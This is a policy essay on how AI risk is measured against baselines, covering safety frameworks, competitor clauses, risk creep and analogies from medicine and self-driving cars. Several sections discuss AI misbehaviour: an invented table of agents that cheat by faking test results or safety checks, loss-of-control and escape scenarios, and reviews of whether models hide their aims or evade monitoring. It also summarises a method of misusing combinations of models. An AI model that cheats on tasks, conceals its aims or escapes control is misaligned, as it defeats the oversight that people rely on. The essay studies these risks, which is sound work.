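The framework's "High" threshold for biology is clearer. It compares beginners who have the model with beginners who have unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Because the year is fixed, a developer can't weaken the standard by releasing slightly better models one after another. But the threshold only covers beginners making known weapons. The "Critical" threshold above it covers experts developing new ones, or a model that does the whole job without people. Neither threshold covers an expert who gets help with a known weapon.

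OpenAI's test is also one of five that a danger must meet. Another requires thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the framework only applies to specific, named and measurable dangers. A danger that nobody has thought of can't qualify, because it must first be described.

The framework's wording may change, since OpenAI was rewriting it in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company no longer thought the framework fitted the systems it was building. Two weeks later, OpenAI still used the framework to classify Astra.

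OpenAI says Meta's Frontier AI Framework informed its five criteria. In the 2025 version, Meta reserved its most serious category for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack, and said it would stop development if it could not reduce the risk. Read literally, "uniquely" excludes a model from this category if another available model or tool would also make the attack possible. If two companies built equally dangerous models at the same time, neither model would be unique. Meta had a lower category for models that give significant uplift without enabling the whole attack, and said it would not release those. This lower category covers some of the models excluded from the top one, depending on what Meta compares them with when it measures uplift.

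California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. OpenAI's is the *Frontier Governance Framework*. The law covers incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, including those in which a model gave expert-level help with a biological weapon. But it excludes risk from information a model outputs if that information is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model).

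This exclusion clearly covers a chatbot that repeats a page of a textbook. The exclusion has no reference year, so its baseline moves as people publish more. Other AI models don't count as public sources, but a website might, even if someone copied its text from a chatbot.

The exclusion is hard to apply when a model assembles public facts into advice for one person's problem. Both groups in Zhang and colleagues' study could search the whole internet, and the group with AI still did far better. If much of what those people needed was online already, the models helped by finding, selecting and explaining it. A developer could argue that the exclusion applies because every fact in such an answer is public. A regulator could reply that facts scattered over forty papers are not in a "substantially similar form" to a direct answer. The regulator's reading fits the evidence better because it takes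 into account the help that led to the AI group's better results.

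## Earlier and rival AI models as the baseline

When developers judge a new model, they often count other AI models among the places where people could already find dangerous information, though these don't count under California's exclusion. The comparison is easy to make because a developer can run the same tests on its last model, or on a competitor's, without recruiting beginners or guessing how many attackers there are. But the baseline keeps changing, because each model that passes is added to it.

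### How small increases add up

A developer might accept a new model if it is at most 5 per cent riskier than the one before. If ten releases in a row each added the full 5 per cent, the tenth could be accepted despite being about 63 per cent riskier than the model that preceded the first.

| Release | Risk (original model = 100) | Against the previous release | Against the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
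| 1 | 105 | +5%, passes | +5%, passes |
| 2 | 110 | +5%, passes | +10%, fails |
| 5 | 128 | +5%, passes | +28%, fails |
| 10 | 163 | +5%, passes | +63%, fails |

Suppose a developer allows each release to be at most 5 per cent riskier than the one before, and ten releases in a row each increase the risk by exactly 5 per cent. All ten pass, and the last carries 1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63 times the original model's risk. If the developer had kept comparing with the original model, the second release would have failed the same 5 per cent rule.

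Competition makes risk grow faster. If three companies take turns, each releasing a model 5 per cent riskier than the riskiest one on the market, then after ten releases each, the risk is 1.05³⁰ ≈ 4.3 times as high. A developer can also get round a limit on the increase per release by releasing more often. Under a 5 per cent limit, for example, two releases can raise the risk by about 10 per cent.

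A moving baseline can be stricter than a fixed one. If releases get safer over time, comparing each with the previous one preserves most of the improvement, while a baseline fixed in the past would let the developer return to that earlier level of safety. Using the safest release so far as the baseline would keep the improvements and prevent a gradual decline in safety across releases. But one very cautious release, perhaps a model that refused half of its users' requests, would then set the standard for every later one.

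### The same drift in medicine

In non-inferiority trials of drugs, statisticians call this slippage bio-creep. Suppose the current drug cures 70 per cent of patients, a placebo cures 50 per cent, and the non-inferiority margin is 10 points. If each new drug is 8 points worse than the one before, cure rates fall from 70 per cent to 62, 54 and then 46. With trials large enough to show that each loss is under 10 points, all three new drugs pass, even though the last is worse than a placebo.

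Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010), in *Bio-creep in non-inferiority clinical trials*, simulated series of non-inferiority trials and found that bio-creep was rare unless the older drug's effect changed between trials. An antibiotic, for example, can become less effective as bacteria develop resistance to it. An AI model's safeguards also become less effective as people find and share ways around them, so a new model that is as safe as the old one is today may be less safe than the old one was when its developer approved it.

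Medical devices provide a less reassuring precedent. In the United States, a company can often sell a new device without a clinical trial if it shows that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. That older device may have reached the market the same way, and some of these chains of comparison go back to products on sale before 1976, when Congress first gave the regulator broad powers over devices. Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013), in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*, traced one hip implant back through 95 devices over more than five decades. Its maker had recalled it because too many patients needed it replaced, and surgeons had already stopped using some of the earlier devices in the chain for similar reasons.

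AI devices go through the same process. Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger (2023) studied AI-based devices that the US regulator cleared between 2019 and 2021, and found that more than a third descended from products without AI. In radiology, the AI's task often changed along the chain of devices. The task can also change from one language model to the next. A developer that compares an AI agent with its previous chatbot, using the chatbot's tests, could find no added risk only because those tests didn't include access to a password or a bank account.

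### Pre-AI and post-AI baselines

A post-AI baseline rises whenever someone releases a riskier model, while a pre-AI baseline stays fixed. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns that with post-AI baselines, each new model can look safe enough even as the combined risk from all models becomes unacceptable. Alaga and Chen found that developers were inconsistent about which baseline they used. They recommend that developers name their baseline, disclose more about what drives the risk, and prepare to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high. The last recommendation is the hardest to follow because no single developer controls the total risk.

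Even a single document can use inconsistent baselines. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published to meet its legal obligations, compares a model with the tools of 2021 in the middle tier for biological and chemical weapons. In the tier below, it compares the model with "publicly available information or search engines" and gives no year. One description of the lowest tier for cyberattacks is help "equivalent to publicly available resources". More resources become publicly available all the time, and the wording doesn't make clear whether they include models that anyone can download.

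Anthropic's policy gives the best AI models of 2023 as an example of a baseline for help with novel weapons, but its threshold for known weapons refers only to significant help and names no year. OpenAI's baseline is 2021, and the two-year gap matters a lot because ChatGPT was released in late 2022. Help that the best chatbots of 2023 could already give would count as new against OpenAI's baseline but not against Anthropic's 2023 example.

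According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a fixed baseline is clear and consistent but could put a developer at a disadvantage if its rivals go ahead with weaker safeguards. Counting only the risk a model adds to what already exists avoids this problem but can let risk rise gradually, which the Forum calls "risk creep". The Forum regards the choice between the two approaches as an open question.

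The choice of baseline depends on the purpose of the comparison. A company deciding whether to withhold one model needs the post-AI figure, while a government deciding how much danger from AI the public should have to accept needs the pre-AI one. A developer could publish both, since the post-AI figure alone would not give the government what it needs.

### Clauses about weaker rivals

Several developers have reserved the right to relax their safeguards when a competitor's are weaker. Williams and colleagues found in October 2025 that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. Microsoft, for instance, considered what a model adds beyond the tools already available, including models anyone can download.

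Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, made an exception only for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The October 2024 version made the exception much wider. If another developer passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards because its contribution to the risk would be small. It would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

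OpenAI added its clause in April 2025. It allows the company to adjust its safeguards once it has rigorously confirmed that another developer released a highly capable model without comparable safeguards. The adjustment must not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI must announce the adjustment, keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to support its claim that they are stronger. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing even a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one.

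Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that sentence in September 2025 but kept a narrower provision about security against model theft. Under that provision, Google DeepMind may lower the security level for a model whose capabilities aren't meaningfully different from those of publicly available models with weaker security. This is easier to defend than relaxing a product's safeguards, since a thief gains little from stealing what others already offer. Google DeepMind also argues that some measures benefit society much less unless the whole industry adopts them.

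Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026. According to GovAI, the company had originally committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next danger level. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, notes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the company had always warned it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones, although readers could easily get the impression it had bound itself.

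The version in force since July 2026 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what other companies do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the two can differ widely. For AI that could automate research, Anthropic recommends that the industry provide a strong argument that not even top states could cause a catastrophe by stealing the model. Anthropic itself plans to complete ambitious security research projects and to log and analyse all critical development work.

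Anthropic therefore no longer needs a special clause to relax a fixed requirement. Instead, it has rules for arguing from a rival's risk. If the industry's absolute risk is high, and the company justifies going ahead partly by its small share, it must publish four things:

- how its models and safeguards compare with competitors'
- how much the comparison influenced its risk assessment
- what benefits, if any, come from going ahead
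- what it did to alert the public and encourage regulation.

If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints some of the directors, must approve the report along with the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy. These rules make the argument visible, but they don't limit how much risk it can justify.

Some of Anthropic's other commitments raise its standards based on how it compares with rivals. If it has a clear lead in building a model that can automate AI research, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all its close competitors can make such a case, it will delay until its own safeguards match theirs. But neither commitment applies when even one careless competitor is close behind, which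 is when a race is most dangerous. Anthropic also says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but this is a statement of intent rather than a commitment.

OpenAI's position is less settled because of the rewrite of its framework, and on 28 September 2026 the company was still working on a framework for its training safeguards. The April 2025 clause is therefore the wording to judge OpenAI by until a new clause replaces it. OpenAI's legal framework may limit how far the clause can go, since under it OpenAI does not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, although OpenAI itself judges what is acceptable.

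Safeguards can use enough computing power to make such clauses tempting. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring, which samples every piece of text its most capable models produce, increases the computing power needed by roughly 20 per cent. A rival without this monitoring could do the same work with about a sixth less computing power.

### When matching a rival adds no risk

The justification for these clauses is that strong safeguards on one model are wasted if an attacker can simply use another. To rely on this argument, a developer has to know what its rival's model can do and how well the rival guards it, and Williams and colleagues doubt that it can. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections, it had not yet determined whether its own model had passed the relevant threshold. Judging a competitor's model is harder, since the competitor may exaggerate the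 model's abilities in public and keep some safeguards secret. Companies have occasionally tested each other's models by agreement, but a company looking for a reason to relax its safeguards is a poor judge of the results. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival depends on the same uncertain information.

Williams and colleagues argue that, even with perfect information, misuse risk stays the same only under certain conditions, and they list three for the case of two equally capable models.

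A developer can point to a riskier model to justify weaker safeguards only if nearly all would-be attackers have already found that model. Some will try the best-known chatbot and give up if it refuses. Suppose 100 people want help with an attack, and 30 of them know that a little-known model will give it. The other 70 use a famous model with strong safeguards. If an attempt succeeds 10 per cent of the time with the little-known model and 1 per cent of the time with the famous one, the expected number of successes is 30 × 0.10 + 70 × 0.01 = 3.7. If the famous model's developer lowers its safeguards to match the little-known model's, the expected number rises to 100 × 0.10 = 10.

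Attackers also have to be able to switch models easily. Williams and colleagues think attackers usually can, but not always. A downloadable model may need expensive hardware and some technical skill, while a chatbot needs only a browser. Uplift trials test beginners without much skill, who are the most likely to stay with the familiar product.

Finally, attackers must gain nothing by using the two models together, which Williams and colleagues consider unlikely. They cite *Adversaries can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024), which showed that an attacker can split a harmful task, using a strong, well-guarded model for the difficult parts that look innocent and a weak, unguarded one for the easy parts that look malicious. Two models with different strengths may also each have knowledge the other lacks. Relaxing the second model's safeguards then gives attackers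 abilities that neither model offered alone.

The conditions are most plausible for a skilled and determined group, which would search for the weakest safeguards and could run any model it found. A developer may well be right that its extra safeguards achieve little against such a group, unless the group gains from combining models. That argument is much weaker for impulsive or unskilled attackers. Since a developer can't easily set safeguards for one group and not the other, it would have to show that the conditions hold for almost everyone who might do serious harm.

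### Why accidents grow with the number of users

This reasoning does not apply to accidents. An attacker looks for the model with the weakest safeguards, so that model can determine what is possible for everybody. Someone who gets dangerous medical advice gets it from whichever chatbot they happen to use, so accidents add up across all users of all models.

Say a small company's chatbot has 10 million users and gives seriously harmful advice to 5 in every million of them each year. A larger company's chatbot has 90 million users and gives such advice to 1 in every million.

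| | Small company | Large company | Total people harmed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large company keeps its safeguards | 50 | 90 | 140 |
| Large company matches its rival | 50 | 450 | 500 |

The large company has adopted a standard that was already on the market, and the harm has more than tripled. In this case, the rival's weak standard does not justify the large company lowering its own.

The risk of a model escaping human control is more like the risk of accidents than the risk of misuse. Williams and colleagues consider two models that each have a 1 per cent chance of causing a loss-of-control event. If the chances are independent, having both models almost doubles the risk, to 1.99 per cent. They also worry that escaped models could exchange code and strategies, which would make the combined risk greater than the sum of the individual risks.

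### A small share of a large risk

Some critics reject arguments from marginal risk regardless of these conditions. A laboratory with a 1 per cent monthly chance of starting a pandemic doesn't become acceptable because another laboratory is equally careless. Williams and colleagues remark that it is hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers. They find similar reasoning in biosecurity, where one more laboratory working with a virus may add little risk if several already do, but those laboratories are strictly regulated.

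Critics also doubt that each developer's marginal share of the danger is small enough to be acceptable. With between three and ten frontier developers, each would seem to account for a tenth to a third of it. Even a tenth is far too much if the danger is human extinction.

The reply is that the last developer's share can be much smaller than that. Suppose three developers are each 80 per cent likely to build an AI system capable of killing everyone, and each is 90 per cent likely to fail to align it, meaning to give it aims that people can live with. Whoever builds such a system first decides the outcome, because a safe one would stop dangerous ones from following. With n developers,

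risk = (1 − 0.2ⁿ) × 0.9.

| Developers | Chance that someone builds the system | Risk of catastrophe | Added by the last developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.28% | 2.88 points |

The third developer adds only 2.88 points because it makes a difference only when neither of the other two builds the system, which happens 4 per cent of the time.

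The arithmetic is right, but it is a poor defence of the third developer. Because the three developers are identical, each can truthfully say that if it alone left the race, the risk would fall by only 2.88 points. Together, their marginal shares add up to 8.64 of the 89.28 points of total risk. The other 80 or so points are not counted in any developer's marginal risk, although all of the risk would disappear if the three agreed to stop. A tiny marginal share can therefore be a sign that the total risk is already very high. Anthropic's promise to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if its own addition is small, would at least make the larger risk public.

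Courts have faced a similar problem. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who spends time in five asbestos mines, where exposure in any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's operator can argue that the worker would have become ill without exposure at that mine. In some jurisdictions, courts would still hold all five operators liable.

The critics' simple division is more accurate when each risk is small. If three developers each have an independent 1 per cent chance of losing control, the total risk is 2.97 per cent and the third developer adds 0.98 percentage points, almost exactly a third. The third developer adds less if all three use the same technology and the main uncertainty is whether that technology is safe, because then they will probably all succeed or all fail.

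A newcomer may also change how the others behave. If the third developer's arrival makes everyone hurry, and each developer's chance of failing at alignment rises from 90 to 95 per cent, the total risk becomes 94.24 per cent, and the newcomer has added 7.84 points instead of 2.88. But a newcomer that was much better at alignment could reduce the risk. Suppose it had a 50 per cent chance of failing, the other two stayed at 90, and each was equally likely to finish first. The total would then fall from 86.4 per cent with two developers to about 76 per cent with three.

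That last case is close to Anthropic's reasoning that if careful developers dropped out, they would lose the ability to do safety research and the least careful would set the pace of development. This is a better argument than saying the developer's share of the risk is small, because it would justify taking part even if the share were large. But it holds only if the developer is safer than its rivals and doesn't speed them up. Anthropic defines a marginal risk analysis as one that accounts for the risks "unavoidably" posed by other AI systems, but how much of a rival's risk is unavoidable depends partly on what the other companies do.

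### What the EU Code of Practice allows

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, allows a more limited comparison. A developer can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model on a particular risk, and may then skip the independent outside evaluation that the Code otherwise expects for that risk.

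The reference model's developer must have taken it through the Code's full risk process and judged its risk acceptable, unless the model was already on the market when the Code came out. The company making the comparison must know the reference model well, including its abilities and safeguards. The Code assumes that a company knows its own models this well. For anyone else's model, the company needs all the relevant information, including the parameters (the numbers that training produces), so a rival's closed chatbot will rarely qualify. The new model must also score no higher than the reference on relevant tests of dangerous abilities, apart from a negligible margin of error, and the company must not foresee any new route to serious harm.

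Comparing a new model with an accepted one saves a developer some evaluation work, whereas the competitors' clauses could let a developer justify weaker safeguards by comparison with a careless rival. Requiring the reference model to be acceptable also rules out the argument that one more dangerous product can be released because those already on the market are very dangerous.

The allowance for older models is a weakness, like the allowance for medical devices sold before 1976. The Code partly makes up for it by disqualifying any reference model that there is good reason to think is unacceptably risky. A model may also score the same as its predecessor on every old test and still be riskier, for example because its developer has connected it to more tools, so the developer also has to check for such differences.

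Security is an exception, because the Code allows a comparison with what rivals have released. A developer doesn't have to meet the Code's security commitment for a model less capable than one whose parameters anyone can download. The reasoning, like Google DeepMind's, is that nobody needs to steal an inferior model. Williams and colleagues find it less clear whether EU rules permit comparisons with competitors for safeguards against other risks.

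### Ranking models against each other

Public rankings make it easy to compare rival models. Suppose a testing company runs five AI agents through the same tasks and publishes how often each one cheats. The figures below are invented, and the last column shows how many of 10,000 similar tasks each agent would cheat on at its published rate.

| Invented agent | Runs with cheating | Multiple of the lowest rate | Cheating in 10,000 similar tasks |
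|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 1% | 1 | 100 |
| Agent B | 4% | 4 | 400 |
| Agent C | 8% | 8 | 800 |
| Agent D | 50% | 50 | 5,000 |
| Agent E | 60% | 60 | 6,000 |

Differences this large would help anyone choosing between these agents for similar work. They would also let every developer except the last claim that its agent cheats less than another. The developer of Agent B could say that B cheats less than a tenth as often as Agent D, and a critic could reply that B cheats four times as often as Agent A. If one company makes both C and E, a rival's claim to be safer than that company means little unless the rival specifies which agent it is comparing against. A new agent that cheated in 55 per cent of runs would still be an improvement on Agent E.

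The ranking doesn't show whether 1 per cent is good enough, which depends partly on what the cheating consists of and who would notice it. An agent that fakes a test result in a hobby project does little harm, while one that invents a safety check at a chemical plant could kill people. It also depends on how many tasks the agent is given. A firm that gave Agent A 100,000 tasks would get about 1,000 cases of cheating, twice as many as the 500 it would get by giving Agent D 1,000 tasks. The table also has no figures for human workers. If the invoice firm's clerks faked a check once in 1,000 invoices, the best agent in the table, cheating at its tested rate, would cheat ten times as often as the staff it replaced.

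## Not deploying as the baseline

A firm that is unhappy with every agent in such a ranking can decide to use none of them. The invoices still need approval, so the clerks or the old script will keep approving them and making errors. Other risks, such as a model sabotaging a company's research, exist only if the company uses the model.

Using "no deployment" as the baseline can support opposite conclusions. If an activity would continue without AI, rejecting a system that makes it safer means that some people are harmed who otherwise wouldn't be. But deployment adds all of the risk when that risk comes only from the system. Many deployments involve both kinds of risk. A therapy chatbot may help someone who would otherwise wait months for treatment, and it may also give advice that no therapist would give.

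### The cost of waiting for better cars

In 2016 Mark Rosekind, then head of the US road safety regulator, pointed out that 35,200 people had died on American roads the year before, and asked how many more would die while the country waited for perfect automated cars. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, researchers at the US policy institute RAND, tried to answer him in *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives*.

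Kalra and Groves's 2017 model compares release policies by the number of road deaths under each. The most permissive policy lets people use automated cars as soon as they are 10 per cent safer than the average human driver. The stricter policies make people wait until the cars are 75 or 90 per cent safer. Nobody knew how the technology would develop, so Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios. RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles* summarises these as different combinations of how the cars might be introduced, adopted and improved.

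Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* reports that releasing the vehicles early saved more lives than waiting in nearly all conditions over 15 years, and in every combination the researchers explored over 30 years. The largest differences were hundreds of thousands of lives. Early release does better in the model because people get slightly safer cars for more years, and because the cars improve faster once they are on the road.

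A much simpler example with invented numbers shows where the benefit comes from. In it, a country has 40,000 road deaths a year, and automated cars do a tenth of the driving, which would cause 4,000 of those deaths if people did it. The cars go on sale when they are 10 per cent safer than people and improve steadily to 75 per cent safer over ten years. On average they are 42.5 per cent safer over the decade, so they save an average of 1,700 lives a year, and 3,000 a year after that. The example assumes that cars kept off the road for those ten years would also reach 75 per cent, through testing alone.

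| | Release at 10% safer | Wait ten years for 75% safer |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved, years 1–10 | 17,000 | 0 |
| Lives saved, years 11–30 | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Total | 77,000 | 60,000 |

The whole difference here comes from the first decade. If the cars learn mostly from real traffic, as RAND assumed, cars kept in testing would not reach 75 per cent on time, and waiting would lead to more deaths.

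The driving record since 2017 supports some of these assumptions better than others. Waymo's 82 per cent reduction in injury crashes leaves little doubt that automated cars can be much safer than the average driver. It is less clear whether they improve quickly through use. Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, credits Waymo's progress to data from its early service that simulators couldn't supply. That is plausible, but Waymo's researchers had already found a reduction of 80 per cent over the first 7.1 million driverless miles. A change from 80 to 82 per cent isn't evidence of rapid learning, though the software may have improved while its routes got harder.

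Waymo also didn't follow the policy RAND recommended. Skorburg notes that the company spent more than a decade on development before opening its fully driverless service to the public. If its cars were already about 80 per cent better on injuries by then, its record is weak evidence of what would happen with a fleet released when it was only 10 per cent better. RAND's largest projected savings also depend on very wide use, and Waymo's 271 million miles are less than 0.01 per cent of what Americans drive in a year.

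The usual objection to early release is that crashes could destroy public trust and slow adoption for years. In the invented country, the early policy loses its entire advantage if distrust keeps away 28 per cent of users from year eleven onwards, because 28 per cent of 60,000 lives is about 17,000. Such a large and lasting loss isn't absurd, since cars that are only 10 per cent safer would still have many fatal crashes, and each would get more news coverage than an ordinary crash.

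The best-known test of this objection is ambiguous. In October 2023, a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a woman in San Francisco after another car had knocked her into its path, and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and General Motors stopped funding the service in December 2024. Waymo kept expanding, so most of the damage fell on one company. California's regulator also accused Cruise of withholding information about the crash, so it is hard to tell how much of the reaction was to the crash itself.

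### Chatbots, waiting lists and clinicians

Waiting harms patients too, and researchers can measure that harm more directly than they can for cars. They can compare a medical chatbot with a waiting list, a clinician, or whatever people normally do at home.

*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin et al., 2025) compared a chatbot called Therabot with a waiting list. The researchers randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to one or the other. After four weeks, the depression scores of the depressed participants had fallen by 6.1 points with the chatbot and by 2.6 points on the waiting list. Comparing the two groups avoids crediting the chatbot with the 2.6-point drop that happened without it. The researchers also monitored the conversations and stepped in when a participant seemed to be at risk,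 so the result applies to a supervised chatbot.

Spytska (2025), in *The use of artificial intelligence in psychotherapy*, compared a different chatbot with therapists among 104 women with anxiety disorders who lived in war zones. Half used the chatbot daily, and the others had an hour with a therapist three times a week. On one standard scale, anxiety fell by 30 per cent with the chatbot and 45 per cent with the therapists.

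The two results are compatible, since a chatbot can be better than waiting and worse than a therapist. But each comparison group has its own bias. People who know that treatment is coming may put off doing anything else about their problem. Furukawa and colleagues pooled trials of therapy for depression in 2014 and found that people on waiting lists did worse than people who got no treatment. A waiting list may therefore exaggerate how much a chatbot helps someone who has no prospect of care. Spytska's comparison is unusually demanding, because few patients get three hours of therapy a week.

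Similar differences appear when chatbots give medical advice. *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann et al., 2025) compared Google's AMIE system with 20 primary care doctors in 159 text consultations with actors playing patients. AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate, and specialists preferred it on 30 of 32 measures of quality. But doctors rarely work by text chat, and actors know which symptoms they are supposed to have.

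*Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing what happens when nobody sees a doctor. In the study, 1,298 people in Britain worked through written medical scenarios, some with help from a language model and the rest with whatever they would normally use at home. The models alone named a relevant condition in about 95 per cent of cases. People using the models did so in fewer than 35 per cent, which was no better than the control group. Those models are out of date, and newer ones may ask better questions. But the result is a reason not to assume that a system that compares well with doctors must also help a patient who has no doctor.

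A clinic that is considering a chatbot needs to know what its own patients would get instead. Suppose that within two months 20 per cent of patients recover on a waiting list, 35 per cent with a chatbot and 50 per cent with a therapist. If a share p of the clinic's patients would otherwise see a therapist in that time, then

recovery rate without the chatbot = 20% + 30% × p.

The chatbot does better as long as p is less than a half. A clinic with a long queue should probably use it, but a clinic with free appointments should not offer it as a replacement. The clinic's decisions can also change p. If managers stop hiring therapists because they now have a chatbot, patients lose the therapists who would have joined, and a comparison with today's queue would miss that loss.

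### Utah's prescribing pilots

Regulators have to decide which of these comparisons a product must pass. In October 2026, Utah allowed Nolla Health's AI system to write initial prescriptions for acne (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The service starts at $4.99 a month, and the AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. The pilot lasts one year (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*).

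Physicians' review loosens in stages:

- For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before the patient gets it.
- Up to the 500th patient, physicians review the AI's decisions afterwards.
- From then on, they check a weekly sample.

Each of these stages holds the AI to a doctor's standard, because the test is a doctor's judgement. If the doctors reject none of the first 100 prescriptions, the true rejection rate could still be as high as 3 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. If they reject none of the first 500, the upper limit falls to 0.6 per cent. That limit seems reasonable for a skin cream but would be weak evidence of safety for a drug that could kill somebody.

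Like any measure based on agreement, a clean record would also miss mistakes that the AI and the physician share. For example, some acne creams are unsuitable during pregnancy. If a patient doesn't mention that she is pregnant and the AI doesn't ask, a physician reading the same answers may approve an unsuitable cream. Following up with patients later would catch some of these cases.

An AI that makes a few more errors than a doctor might still be acceptable because some patients would not otherwise see a doctor. They might use a shop-bought cream or nothing, and a cheap prescription could be better than either even if it is sometimes the wrong one. This argument doesn't apply to patients who give up an appointment they would otherwise have kept. Utah could find out how many patients are in each group by asking them at sign-up what they would have done without the service. The review stages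 can't provide this information because physicians see only people who used the AI.

The weight of the "no visit" baseline depends on the treatment, as the range of uses in Utah shows. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) lists prescription refills and care plans for pelvic floor therapy among the state's new pilots. Bruce adds that Utah already let another company's AI renew nearly 200 common medications. A person with acne can usually wait for an appointment, but somebody who runs out of blood pressure tablets may not be able to. A doctor has also already judged that the tablets suit this patient, so an AI that renews them has less to decide. But doctors sometimes notice at a renewal appointment that a patient's health has changed, and an automatic renewal removes that chance.

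### Risks that exist only with the system

This reasoning doesn't help with a danger that has no existing version. Murray, Barrett and colleagues, whose method estimates cyberattack risk with and without AI, note that marginal risk works differently for loss of control because there is no "baseline" in those scenarios. This is probably because the AI itself takes the attacker's place. Criminals break into computers without language models, so analysts can count past break-ins and ask how much AI adds. Without AI, no AI system can escape its developer's control, so the marginal risk of that scenario equals its absolute risk.

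A record of past events also makes bad estimates easier to catch. To test whether expert review worked, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve baseline probabilities they sent to a security expert, along with the reasons given for those three. The expert objected to all three. A reviewer could hardly spot a false estimate of the probability that a model hides its aims from its developers, because there are no case histories to compare it with. Murray and colleagues concede that their choice of scenarios favours historically common ones, and that their method probably underestimates the total when a few extreme events cause most of the harm. Both weaknesses matter more for loss of control than for ransomware.

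A developer therefore has to argue for an absolute claim. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning an AI system acting on aims its developers didn't intend, is low. Three of its eight main claims are that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that Anthropic would probably prevent many kinds of harmful action from ending in catastrophe. The argument rests partly on the company's experience with its previous models, which it uses as evidence about how the new models behave. The usual comparison would instead treat the previous models' risk as a level that people already accept.

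In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the argument on behalf of METR, a research group that evaluates frontier models. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July 2026, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

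They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight. They relied only on the internal version of Anthropic's report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, though it removed nothing. Their agreement supports Anthropic's conclusion about the models of July 2026, but it doesn't extend to more capable models because it rested mainly on those models' limited capability. A robotaxi company with a weak safety argument can still point out that human drivers crash too, but there is no comparable human record to support a weak argument that an AI system won't escape control.

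The pattern was similar when METR reviewed what Anthropic wrote about AI that automates research and development. In May, METR (2026) agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models was very low, but it would probably have disagreed based only on the evidence in Anthropic's February report. That evidence included a small survey about model use, and Anthropic's summary counted a missing answer as a "no". METR relied instead on other evidence, including its own evaluations and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field since its release. The absence of such reports is informative, but it could be observed only after the release, so it couldn't have helped anyone decide whether to release the model.

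In November, with much more access to private data, METR again agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk had been low in July. It also found it plausible that the models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then.

### "No action" as a forecast

Economists who assess government rules routinely describe what would happen if the government did nothing. *Circular A-4* (2003), the US budget office's guidance for federal agencies, defines this case as the best assessment of how the world would look without the proposed action. Analysts must consider how markets and other regulations would change, and how many people would comply. They may assume that the future will resemble the present only if that is a reasonable forecast.

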